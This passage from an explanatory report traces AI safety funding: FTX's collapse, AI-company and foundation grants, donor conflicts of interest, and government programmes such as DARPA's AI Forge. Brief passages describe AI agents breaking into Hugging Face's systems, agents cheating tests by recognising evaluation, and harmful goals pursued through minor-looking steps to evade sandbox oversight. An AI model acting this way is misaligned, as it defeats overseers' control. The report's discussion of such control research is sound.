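Through regranting, the fund let more than 100 "regrantors" propose grants from budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. The staff checked their proposals mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June. The staff still liked this method best, because they found projects they would not otherwise have heard of and spent less than half as much time per dollar as on the open call. The open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, but most of the interesting ones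 came from people who already worked on these subjects or were involved in effective altruism.

The largest AI grant the fund described was $5 million for Ought, a non-profit that was building a research assistant on top of a language model. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, got $1.5 million for alignment theory. Katja Grace's AI Impacts got up to $250,000 to repeat a survey of AI researchers, about five times its 2015 award from the Future of Life Institute. More than 20 university students got $3,000 to $20,000 each for summer projects, mostly on AI safety.

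### The collapse and the grantees

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Bankman-Fried's trading firm held a large amount of a token that FTX itself had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, which exposed an $8 billion shortfall in FTX's accounts. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

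Some grantees never received the money they expected, while others feared they would have to return money they already had. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's (2023) summary of a Reuters investigation, at least 20 researchers at top universities had grants of over $100,000, and grants to university projects totalled more than $13 million. Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had to drop out when his funding failed, according to PYMNTS.

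The fund had also announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that bore on its basic assumptions about the future of AI. Nick Beckstead, who had run the fund, added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that it would probably never pay them. He advised entrants to save their work for a similar contest at Open Philanthropy. According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, six entries shared $225,000, which was 15% of the largest single prize the Future Fund had offered.

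The evidence about projects that ended consists mostly of cases like these, which don't show how many there were. The evidence about who stepped in is better. Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees in its own areas, including those who wanted to set their FTX money aside for creditors. It later recorded $753,162 to help individuals change their career plans, and listed its support for organisations separately.

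But in November 2022 Open Philanthropy told grantees that it would have to raise its standard for this kind of grant, though it did not yet know by how much. FTX was only part of the reason. Open Philanthropy's available assets had also lost almost half their value over the year because the stock market fell, according to *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023). Within months of each other, one of the field's two largest sources of money had vanished and the other had shrunk.

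The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed $24 million more in 2023 than in 2022. That increase exceeds the $20 million the Future Fund had reported for AI by June 2022, although some of the increase went to other causes. Existing donors could therefore roughly replace the grants the Future Fund had already made, but not the growth it had promised.

### The claims on charities

Under American law, a bankrupt company's estate can often recover gifts the company made in the two years before bankruptcy if it was insolvent at the time. Even an honest recipient may have to return the money, because the company got nothing of equal value in return, as is true of nearly any donation. A charity can still owe the money after spending it.

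By its own account, Lightcone Infrastructure had received about $4 million and spent nearly all of it before FTX collapsed. It offered the FTX estate a large part of its remaining assets, but the estate refused without making a counter-offer. In October 2023 the estate asked the court for permission to subpoena the Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million between May and September 2022, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*. The estate's lawyers complained that the centre had not responded to requests to account for the money voluntarily.

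Most recoveries did not need a lawsuit. The lawyers had a list of over 1,200 donations from all parts of FTX and started with the largest. By 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a summary of a court-appointed examiner's findings. They concluded that the smallest donations weren't worth pursuing, but by then many people with grants of under $50,000 had received letters demanding the money.

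Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced a settlement for the charity's British and American arms, which housed several effective altruist projects. The charity then decided to make those projects separate organisations, so that one legal problem could no longer threaten all of them. The deadline for new claims against most other grantees passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* lists exceptions for anyone the FTX estate had already sued or who had agreed to extend the deadline, and grantees abroad may face longer limits. The estate is still litigating over smaller sums. In January 2026 it appealed against a ruling that let a former employee direct $650,000 of his bonus to a non-profit with ties to effective altruism, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026).

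The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, decided to return its $1.25 million FTX grant without waiting for a legal demand. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside and returned it in 2024, minus legal and administrative costs. The decision was easier for ARC than for most grantees because it still had most of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap.

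By early 2024 the estate expected to repay customers in full, partly because FTX had been an early investor in Anthropic. Its stake fell from 13.56% to about 8% as Anthropic issued new shares, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried May Be The Best Venture Capitalist In Prison History* (2026). The estate sold the shares in 2024. If it had kept them, and further share issues had halved the stake again, its holding would have been worth about $70 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading.

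### Grants from AI companies

AI companies have also paid outside researchers directly, usually in small amounts. In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, announced $10 million in "Superalignment" grants for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The stated reason was concern about superintelligence. Laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. OpenAI had set up a team with the same name that July and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

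The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, opened a fund of just over $10 million in October 2023. According to Manifund, the fund distributed most of its money in 2024 and 2025, has announced no grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down. Together the two programmes come to about $20 million, roughly what Coefficient Giving now commits in a week.

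Newer offers are larger or come with tighter conditions. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia valued this at $250 million over five years, but it can't be used to pay salaries. Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, committed $5 million in September. Small companies can apply only if they don't sell training data themselves, which keeps Mercor from helping its competitors.

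### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and it could become a far larger source of money. Its programme on "AI resilience" covers the safety of AI models, defence against biological and cyber attacks, and the effects of AI on young people. The amounts the foundation has promised, approved and paid are very different, according to figures Manifund collected, partly from Inside Philanthropy:

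| Stage | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | Over $1 billion | Several programmes, over about a year |
| Announced | $815 million | Seven commitments across all programmes |
| Approved | Over $750 million | Grant agreements across all programmes |
| Paid by late September 2026 | Nearly $200 million | All programmes |
| Being finalised in June 2026 | Over $130 million | AI resilience only |
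| Listed publicly by 1 November 2026 | Nothing | AI resilience grants |

The gap between approval and payment is normal, but without a list of recipients, nobody outside the foundation can tell whether they include critics of OpenAI. If the $130 million is part of the $815 million, AI resilience makes up about 16% of what the foundation has announced, and AI safety is only some part of that. Researchers have no way to apply. The foundation may simply be slow, since it had publicly named only three people on its AI resilience team and was recruiting more. In July it hired Michael Belinsky, who had led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, the Schmidts' research foundation.

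### Shares in Anthropic

Several of the field's main donors have owned part of Anthropic almost from the beginning. Tallinn led its first large funding round in May 2021, and Moskovitz, Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) also invested. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences gave about 85% of the money on Manifund's list. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Schmidt had already made fortunes at Facebook, Skype and Google before they invested, so the money for these grants did not necessarily come from Anthropic shares. But if the shares keep rising in value, they will make up a larger part of what these donors can give.

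Anthropic's founders and employees are a newer source of funding. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Those shares were hard to sell at the time. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and the Associated Press put its value at about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day.

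### From shares to grants

Berger's forecast of $40 billion a year is for every kind of charity. To estimate how much of the new wealth could reach AI safety, Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, published a model in July. He started with $310.7 billion of assets that might go to charity:

- $221.5 billion held by the OpenAI Foundation
- $78.3 billion held by Anthropic's founders
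- $10.9 billion held by Anthropic's employees, a cautious figure that a rival estimate puts at $60 billion

Several steps then reduce the total. Owners have to be able to sell, they have to give the money away, and they have to choose AI safety over other causes. Here is the calculation for the founders' $78.3 billion, with illustrative percentages that are not Chuzeville's:

| Step | Assumption | Amount left |
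|---|---|---|
| Ability to sell | They can sell half their shares | $39.2 billion |
| Actual giving | They give 10% of that each year | $3.9 billion a year |
| Choice of cause | 30% goes to AI safety | $1.2 billion a year |

In Chuzeville's main scenario, the founders give $3.68 billion a year to AI safety. They could reach that figure if, for example, they were able to sell 80% of the shares, gave away 12% of the proceeds each year and devoted about half of their giving to AI safety. With more cautious assumptions of 25%, 5% and 10%, the total is $98 million a year. Both sets of assumptions are possible, and the first result is almost 40 times the second.

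The first step has become easier since the listing, although company insiders usually have to wait some months before they can sell. Founders may also want to keep their shares to retain control. The OpenAI Foundation faces a similar choice, because selling its stake would weaken its influence over the company it is supposed to oversee.

Past giving is a reason for caution about the second step. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's foundation held $9.1 billion at the end of 2024 and reported grants of $126 million that year, or 1.4% of that sum. According to Observer, about $82 million of the grants went to a donor-advised fund, an account that can pass the money to working charities at any later date. Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found that this money seems never to have been provided.

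The third step is the hardest to forecast. Many of Anthropic's early employees joined because they worried about AI, so they may favour AI safety more than other rich people do. But someone who already works on AI safety may prefer to give to global health.

In Chuzeville's main scenario, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders together provide $6.84 billion a year for AI safety from 2028, up from $0.41 billion in 2027. The foundation's contribution, $3.17 billion a year, looks much too high for 2028, since it is almost 16 times what the foundation had paid out for all causes by September 2026. The founders' contribution is harder to dismiss. Chuzeville's figures imply that each percentage point of Anthropic the founders own is worth about $7 billion, but a point was worth $17.5 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading.

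Chuzeville also estimated that the field could use $0.92 billion well in 2028, and expected about $20 billion to pile up unspent by the end of 2032. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $0.92 billion in 2026, so his estimate of capacity is probably too low, even allowing for grants that cover several years. But he is right that money can arrive faster than an organisation can hire good people.

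### A fall in AI shares

A field that relies on AI fortunes could lose much of its income when AI shares fall. Stan described independent scrutiny of AI companies as "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its budget rises and falls with the companies' valuations. Those valuations can change quickly. Within a week of going on the market, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. According to Fortune, they were about 45% above that price by 4 December, which implies a value of roughly $2.2 trillion.

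One reply is that a sensible foundation does not spend in line with the market. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by almost half in 2022, yet it recommended over $650 million in grants that year, up from about $400 million in 2021. It still gave GiveWell's recommended charities only $350 million of the $500 million it had tentatively set aside for them. Good Ventures now has less room to keep spending when markets fall, since it held about $10 billion in November 2025 and Coefficient Giving expects to commit over a tenth of that sum to AI safety in a single year. Moskovitz and Tuna can add more from their own fortune, but a fall like the one in 2022 would probably force cuts sooner.

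Another reply is that the risk partly cancels out, because if AI shares crash when progress stalls, dangerous systems are further away and the field needs less money. But shares can also crash while progress continues. A price war, a lawsuit or a financial crisis could ruin one developer while its rivals' models keep getting better. Companies would then be tempted to cut their own safety teams at the same time as outside researchers lost their donors.

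The practical remedy is for donors to sell their shares early and spread the proceeds over many kinds of assets, which they can do now that Anthropic is public. They then give up any later rise in the share price. FTX's grantees would have been much safer if Bankman-Fried had put $1 billion of cash into an independent endowment in 2021, although the estate might have tried to recover that too. New donors also help, but many of them depend on technology shares as well. In September 2026, Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund for AI safety researchers.

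### Researchers and the companies they study

A researcher whose salary comes from an AI company, or from people who own a large part of one, has a reason not to embarrass the company. Funding can also shape research without any pressure on researchers. If a company funds work on making its models easier to control but never funds work on whether it should build them, more of the published research will be about control, even if every paper is honest. Researchers have studied this in medicine for decades, and trials paid for by a drug's manufacturer reach favourable conclusions more often than other trials.

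Defenders of company funding can argue that whoever creates a risk should help pay to reduce it. Companies also have the strongest models and often know most about how those models fail. These are good reasons for companies to pay for research, but not for them to choose the researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's fund was supposed to support scrutiny of the industry, and an outside body, the Meridian Institute, administered it at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over, which put the fund under the industry's own management.

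Redwood Research shows the advantage of outside funding. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. Redwood's main support comes from Coefficient Giving, so it could lose OpenAI's goodwill without having to close. But it still needed OpenAI's permission to see the evidence, whoever funded it.

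Owning shares in AI companies creates a less visible conflict of interest. Suppose a foundation owns $500 million of an AI company and also funds a group that campaigns for strict liability. If the group wins and the company's value falls by 10%, the foundation loses $50 million. The foundation's staff may ignore this potential loss completely, but opponents of the law can still use the shareholding against them, and so can supporters who think the group did not push hard enough.

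Coefficient Giving announced a policy to address this on 22 October 2026. It and Good Ventures invest in some AI and biosecurity companies, and by default they will now donate the shares from those investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets. According to Manifund, the foundation says Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. This is a sacrifice, because any profit from the shares will not fund AI safety work. The policy seems to cover only the two organisations' investments, so it would not change what Moskovitz himself owns.

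The Astralis Foundation, which works mainly in Europe and Asia, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. It has more than a dozen donors, and none of them dominates. By August 2026 it had raised more than $60 million for the year and was aiming for about $100 million, so a funder can refuse money from AI companies and their employees and still grow quickly. However, the published rule does not mention investors, and someone who owns a large stake in Anthropic has much the same interest in its share price as an employee does. A rule that also excluded such investors would rule out both Moskovitz and Tallinn if they still hold their shares, and few organisations in the field could afford to adopt it.

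## Government programmes and their joint funds with donors

Government funding could make AI safety research less dependent on a few wealthy technology donors, because public budgets are less directly tied to AI share prices than those donors' wealth is. The NSF's 2015 letter inviting proposals on safer systems added no new money. But since 2023, the United States and Britain have announced three research programmes worth about $96 million in total, and donors or AI companies have a role in each.

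| Programme | Announced | Planned total | Size and length of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | February 2023 | $20 million | Up to $1.5 million, up to four years |
| Alignment Project (UK) | July 2025 | Over £27 million | Typically £50,000 to £1 million, 6 to 24 months |
| AI Forge (US) | June 2026 | $40 million | $750,000 to $3 million or more, up to one year |

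Open Philanthropy and OpenAI provided $12.5 million of this, and other private backers also contributed. The public share is therefore at most about $84 million, roughly a quarter of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026 alone. Governments also fund safety research in other ways, such as the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

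The US National Science Foundation's (NSF's) *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited American universities and non-profits to work out how to make learning-enabled systems safe with high confidence. These are machines or programs with parts that learn from data, such as self-driving cars. The agency planned to spend $10 million a year for two years, on about nine projects a year. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for the programme, a quarter of the total, for the NSF to pass on to researchers.

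Applicants had to explain in plain English what it would mean for the whole system to be safe, state the conditions under which their claim would hold, and describe how they would test it. Researchers working on a self-driving car, for instance, would have to show that the car stops in time for a pedestrian when travelling at up to 50 kilometres an hour in moderate rain. Showing that its camera recognises 99% of pedestrians would not be enough. The larger projects also had to include experiments on a real system.

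The NSF excluded research that made systems safer only by making them more accurate. It also sent back any proposal that lacked a separate safety plan. These rules made it harder to relabel existing work as AI safety, but a professor who already verified the software of autonomous vehicles could still meet every requirement without changing research topics.

The call's list of failures includes "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is a small-scale version of what the donors feared, although the call does not mention superintelligence. Suppose a program learns a video game in which the prize is always at the right-hand end of the level. It may learn to run to the right rather than to find the prize. If the designers then move the prize, the program will still avoid obstacles skilfully, but it will run to the right-hand end. The NSF also asked for ways to inspect the internal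 logic of a trained model, in case it had learned something that external tests would miss.

The NSF, not Open Philanthropy, ran the peer review and chose which proposals to fund. It barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in any proposal, even unpaid. The donors could watch the review and read the proposals, the unsigned reviews and the later progress reports. This separation was much stricter than in 2015, when Dario Amodei argued for particular proposals on Open Philanthropy's behalf. The donors probably had more influence over the subject of the call, which the NSF said built on the partners' "joint goals". Access to the proposals was also valuable to the donors, because they could separately fund any that the NSF rejected.

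In the first round NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. They averaged about $990,000 each, more than seven times the median research project in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. Most were about robots, vehicles, power systems or programs that learn by trial and error:

- A team at the University of Virginia planned to generate rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails, and then to improve the software until it copes.
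- Researchers in Illinois and South Carolina worked on a "Simplex" design, in which a simple controller that engineers trust takes over when a more capable but less predictable one is about to do something unsafe.
- The University of Wisconsin–Madison's project was about detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data, the problem for which Thomas Dietterich had won a grant in 2015.

Two of the 11 projects focused on programs that generate text or other content. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois wanted to check such programs against safety rules. Harvard's project, the only one whose title mentioned the long term, aimed for mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour.

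Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", but few of the winners were studying anything that a donor worried about superintelligence would recognise as a step towards it. Open Philanthropy had asked for ways to guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems in general, and the winners' research matched that request. Each of its dollars added four dollars of safety research if the NSF would otherwise have spent its own $15 million on unrelated subjects, but only one if the agency would have funded much the same engineering through its existing programmes.

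### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's technology department, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for technical alignment and oversight at around $12 million, less than the new fund. Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest donor, reports $168 million for 2024, but Transformer counted a much narrower category.

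By February 2026 the total had grown to over £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists backers including public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The announcements give no figure for any other backer's contribution.

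The project funds research on two problems set out in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*. The first is how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger "our collective security" even if they try to. The second is how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. Work on the first could still protect people if work on the second failed.

### Why economists and complexity theorists

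The project invites people from fields that have rarely studied AI, including computational complexity, cryptography, game theory and cognitive science. Complexity theorists know how a weak checker can test the claims of a much more powerful party that may be lying. Suppose a colour-blind checker holds two balls, and someone claims that one is red and the other green. The checker hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them in place, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who can't see a difference will guess right half the time, and will pass 20 rounds in a row only about once in a million attempts. The checker can therefore confirm the claim without seeing the colours.

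Alignment researchers would like people to be able to use a similar method to question an AI that knows more than they do. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent this kind of proof in the 1980s, is on the project's advisory board. The method works for the balls because the claim leads to a simple test, but nobody yet knows how to derive such a test from a claim like "this plan is safe".

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the winning projects:

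- LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a "Scientist AI" in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and the team trains the checker to have as little agency as possible.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems. One of their subjects is memory, because a developer can make an AI forget. An inspector could, for example, put the same question to an AI twice without letting it remember its first answer, which is hard to do with a human witness.
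- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a new way to train models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, but many different settings perform well, and it is hard to predict which one the usual methods will reach. With the new method, the chance of ending up at each kind of setting follows a known formula. The researchers want to find out whether they can use this to steer training towards safer models.

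OpenAI gave its reason for funding such work in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. AI companies are best placed to do experiments that need the most capable models, but today's main methods may stop working as AI improves, and outsiders are more likely to have tried something different. This is a good argument for funding theory outside the companies. It is also an argument for not letting the companies choose the projects, since they might prefer ideas close to their own.

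### How AISI chose the projects

Applicants first described the problem and their approach in up to 500 words and the expected results in up to 500 more. AISI judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60 in eight countries. About one applicant in 13 succeeded, compared with one in eight in the 2015 competition.

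UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week between the first deadline and the first decisions. If AISI kept to that timetable, its staff had to assess more than 110 applications a day. That pace would have made it hard to fairly judge a good idea from an economist or cognitive scientist who did not know the field's vocabulary, and these were the people the project most wanted to attract. Each shortlisted team then spent four weeks improving its proposal with an AISI researcher, and a panel that excluded those researchers assessed the result.

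Funding and selection are less separate here than at the NSF. According to the guidance, each backer "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". OpenAI wrote that its grant did not influence selection and only increased the number of approved projects the fund could afford. This is plausible because the grant was announced months after the deadline for full proposals. But Anthropic and Amazon had backed the fund from the start, so the rule gave them a chance to score proposals. Nothing suggests that they misused it. Still, a company could decline to pay for a study that might embarrass it, and the study would then need another backer.

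Some advisors also have ties to applicants or backers. Bengio sits on the advisory board, and his organisation, LawZero, won a grant. Zico Kolter, another member, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties don't show favouritism, because the advisors guide the project's general direction and a separate panel assessed the full proposals. Experts without such ties are hard to find in a small field, but the project would be easier to trust if it published which backer paid for each grant and who stepped aside from each decision.

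It is too early to judge the research, because a project that started in February 2026 and runs for the recommended 6 to 24 months will end between August 2026 and February 2028. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended that projects AISI pays for directly last only four to six months, probably to fit the government's financial year. A university can hardly recruit a researcher in that time, so the other backers' money is better suited to new lines of work.

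The government promised a second round for summer 2026. UK AISI later wrote on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Public funding can therefore be as unpredictable for researchers as donor funding. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist at the launch, has since left to lead Resolution. Resolution's single grant from Coefficient Giving is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

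### What the institute's new name changed

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The institute's grants moved closer to the donors' main concern even though it dropped "safety" from its name. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, under a programme that predates the change. They were meant to protect financial markets, healthcare, transport and other essential systems as AI spreads through them. The later Alignment Project is almost seven times as large and funds research on AI that people can't control. The new name mainly changed how officials describe this research,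 because a machine that disobeys its operators is easy to present as a security problem.

The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when its AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the government's standards agency and is a partner in AI Forge.

### AI Forge

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for a programme on interpretability (the study of why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a model within the limits its operators intend) and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). DARPA leads the programme with the NSF, in collaboration with CAISI. In January 2026 it held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and in June it published 15 research problems for university teams.

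DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the programme by the needs of the armed forces. Soldiers may have to trust AI in life-or-death situations without time for a person to check it, and companies have little commercial reason to solve the resulting problems. But donors have long funded research on several of these problems. DARPA wants tests that a capable agent can't cheat by recognising that it is being tested. It also wants secure "sandboxes", closed environments designed to contain an AI agent whose goals may differ from its operator's.

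A sandbox is hard to run because people can't approve everything an agent does. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, reviewing one day's actions takes about 83 hours. DARPA suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions and checking the rest afterwards or by sampling. If 1% of the actions are high-stakes, the approvals take 50 minutes. This approach depends on sorting the actions correctly, and an agent with a harmful goal could pursue it through a series of steps that each look minor.

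DARPA also writes of keeping "meaningful human control" over more capable future AI, a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. Heather Roff rejected weapons that can learn, but DARPA holds that the benefits of systems that keep learning in the field outweigh the risks. It asks researchers to stop enemies from corrupting what the systems learn. That would help against sabotage, but it doesn't answer Roff's objection that commanders can't foresee the effects of such weapons, since a system can also learn something unexpected from uncorrupted data.

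Universities had until 22 June to describe their abilities, after which DARPA planned to call for short proposals and hold a "Pitch Day". According to DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the agency expects to make several awards a year, limit key staff to American citizens and permanent residents, and have participants share their inventions, preferably under open-source licences. DARPA also said it would revise the list of problems every six months. The $40 million total comes from a defence department announcement that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. If all of it went to research, it would pay for between 13 projects at $3 million each and 53 at $750,000 each.

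AI companies have a larger role in this programme than in the other two. NSF's *AI Forge* explains that a non-profit will administer a forum of companies, universities and government agencies, which will identify, fund and manage the research. The companies can offer models and computing power that no university has. They would also have a say over studies that might find their products unfit for military use, and some of them sell to the armed forces. In 2023 the NSF allowed Open Philanthropy only to observe the review, though Open Philanthropy had less to gain from the results than an AI company does.

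### How officials and donors describe the danger

The three programmes overlap with donors' interests more than their wording suggests:

| Who is writing or speaking | Description of the problem |
|---|---|
| NSF, in its 2023 call | "Undesirable system behaviors" in high-stakes uses |
| Open Philanthropy, on its grant to the same programme | "Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence" |
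| AISI, on the Alignment Project | Future systems that people can't "fully understand or control" |
| Britain's AI minister, on the same project | Lack of trust, which holds back the use of AI |
| DARPA, on AI Forge | AI that is unreliable, opaque or open to attack in military use |
| Resolution, on its grant from Coefficient Giving | Superintelligence, perhaps within a few years |

Of the government programmes, UK AISI uses language closest to the donors'. It describes its subject as "transformative AI", the term Karnofsky used in 2016, and said when announcing the awards that LawZero's work could help in "aligning superintelligent systems". The minister, Kanishka Narayan, talked about trust when he announced the same grants. Both descriptions can be sincere, since a minister has to explain to taxpayers what they will get from the money, and faster adoption of AI is easier to explain than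 protection from systems that do not yet exist.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so their use of the word is no longer evidence of what they fear. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That would include a film recommendation service. The energy department has already announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science. Both American calls are older than the order, so the absence of superintelligence from them is still informative, but a later call that used the word might be about ordinary software.

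### Whether public money followed donors or progress

Donors had been funding AI safety research for more than 20 years, and on a large scale since 2016, before any of these programmes began. This delay suggests that their example alone was not enough to persuade governments to provide large public funds. All three programmes date from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and officials justify each by citing progress in AI. The NSF wrote of systems that "rapidly increase in size" and gain new abilities, and DARPA wrote of the "breathtaking pace" of commercial AI.

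The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme is the best evidence for the donors' influence. A private funder provided a quarter of the planned budget, and the call for proposals came out three months after ChatGPT's release. Agencies usually need longer to agree on a joint programme, so planning probably began before the release. But AI had already been improving visibly for years, and engineers had their own reasons to want safer robots and vehicles.

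The British government announced the Alignment Project with several charities and companies, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined as funders about seven months later. The donors' influence came partly through the project's advisors. One of them, Buck Shlegeris, heads Redwood Research, which has Coefficient Giving as its main funder.

No donor appears among AI Forge's partners. Defence needs are enough to explain why the programme exists, but they don't fully explain its contents. Redwood did much of the early work on containing a model that may be working against its operators, and DARPA now lists a version of that problem as a matter of national security. The idea may have reached the government through AI companies, which also study it. On LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, the post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* shared a letter from the programme's manager,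 Matthew Marge, and called the programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use. The post shows that the safety community welcomed AI Forge, but DARPA had already settled the programme's topics.

Progress in AI therefore explains the timing of the public money better than private giving, but private giving helps explain which problems it funded and who was ready to work on them. Without the donors, governments would probably still have paid for safer vehicles and defences against hackers, but they would have been much less likely to ask complexity theorists how people could question an AI system whose knowledge exceeds their own.

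## Donor-funded legal research on frontier AI and the dispute over its influence

Donors also pay lawyers to work out what governments should require of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One of the main groups, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), spent $5.1 million in 2025, about 1% of what the donors on Manifund's list gave to AI safety that year. Much of the political criticism of the donors has focused on groups like this, because a new law can cost AI companies far more than a research paper can.

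### From the Legal Priorities Project to LawAI

LawAI began as an idea in an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in 2018, according to EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*. Christoph Winter, who now teaches law at Cambridge, founded it two years later as the Legal Priorities Project. Its purpose was legal work that would reduce existential risk and help future generations, so, unlike Peter Asaro's and Heather Roff's research, it existed because of the donors' concern.

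Its early money came from the same few funders as much of the field's:

| Funder | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | Nearly $1.2 million | By July 2022 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Over $260,000 | By July 2022 |
| Effective Altruism Funds | Over $130,000 | By July 2022 |
| Open Philanthropy, general support | $170,000 | June 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy, summer fellowship | $75,000 | Not given |

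The last two rows come from grant notices by Open Philanthropy, one of them reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project*. The Future Fund's money was about equal to the project's revenue for 2022, which Longterm Wiki puts at $1.1 million, so the collapse of FTX could easily have ended the project. But revenue reached $7.85 million in 2024. The grants in the table total about $1.8 million, so most of the later money must have come from other grants. In LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Winter thanks the donors but does not name them. Manifund lists the Astralis Foundation as a funder of the European team. Because LawAI advises governments, it should publish a full list of its donors, and critics can fairly complain that it doesn't.

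The project adopted its current name around 2023 and now describes its aim as promoting "security, welfare, and the rule of law". Its underlying concern has changed less than its wording, as its staff still prepare for transformative AI. Winter wrote that legal decisions in the next few years could plausibly shape humanity's path for decades.

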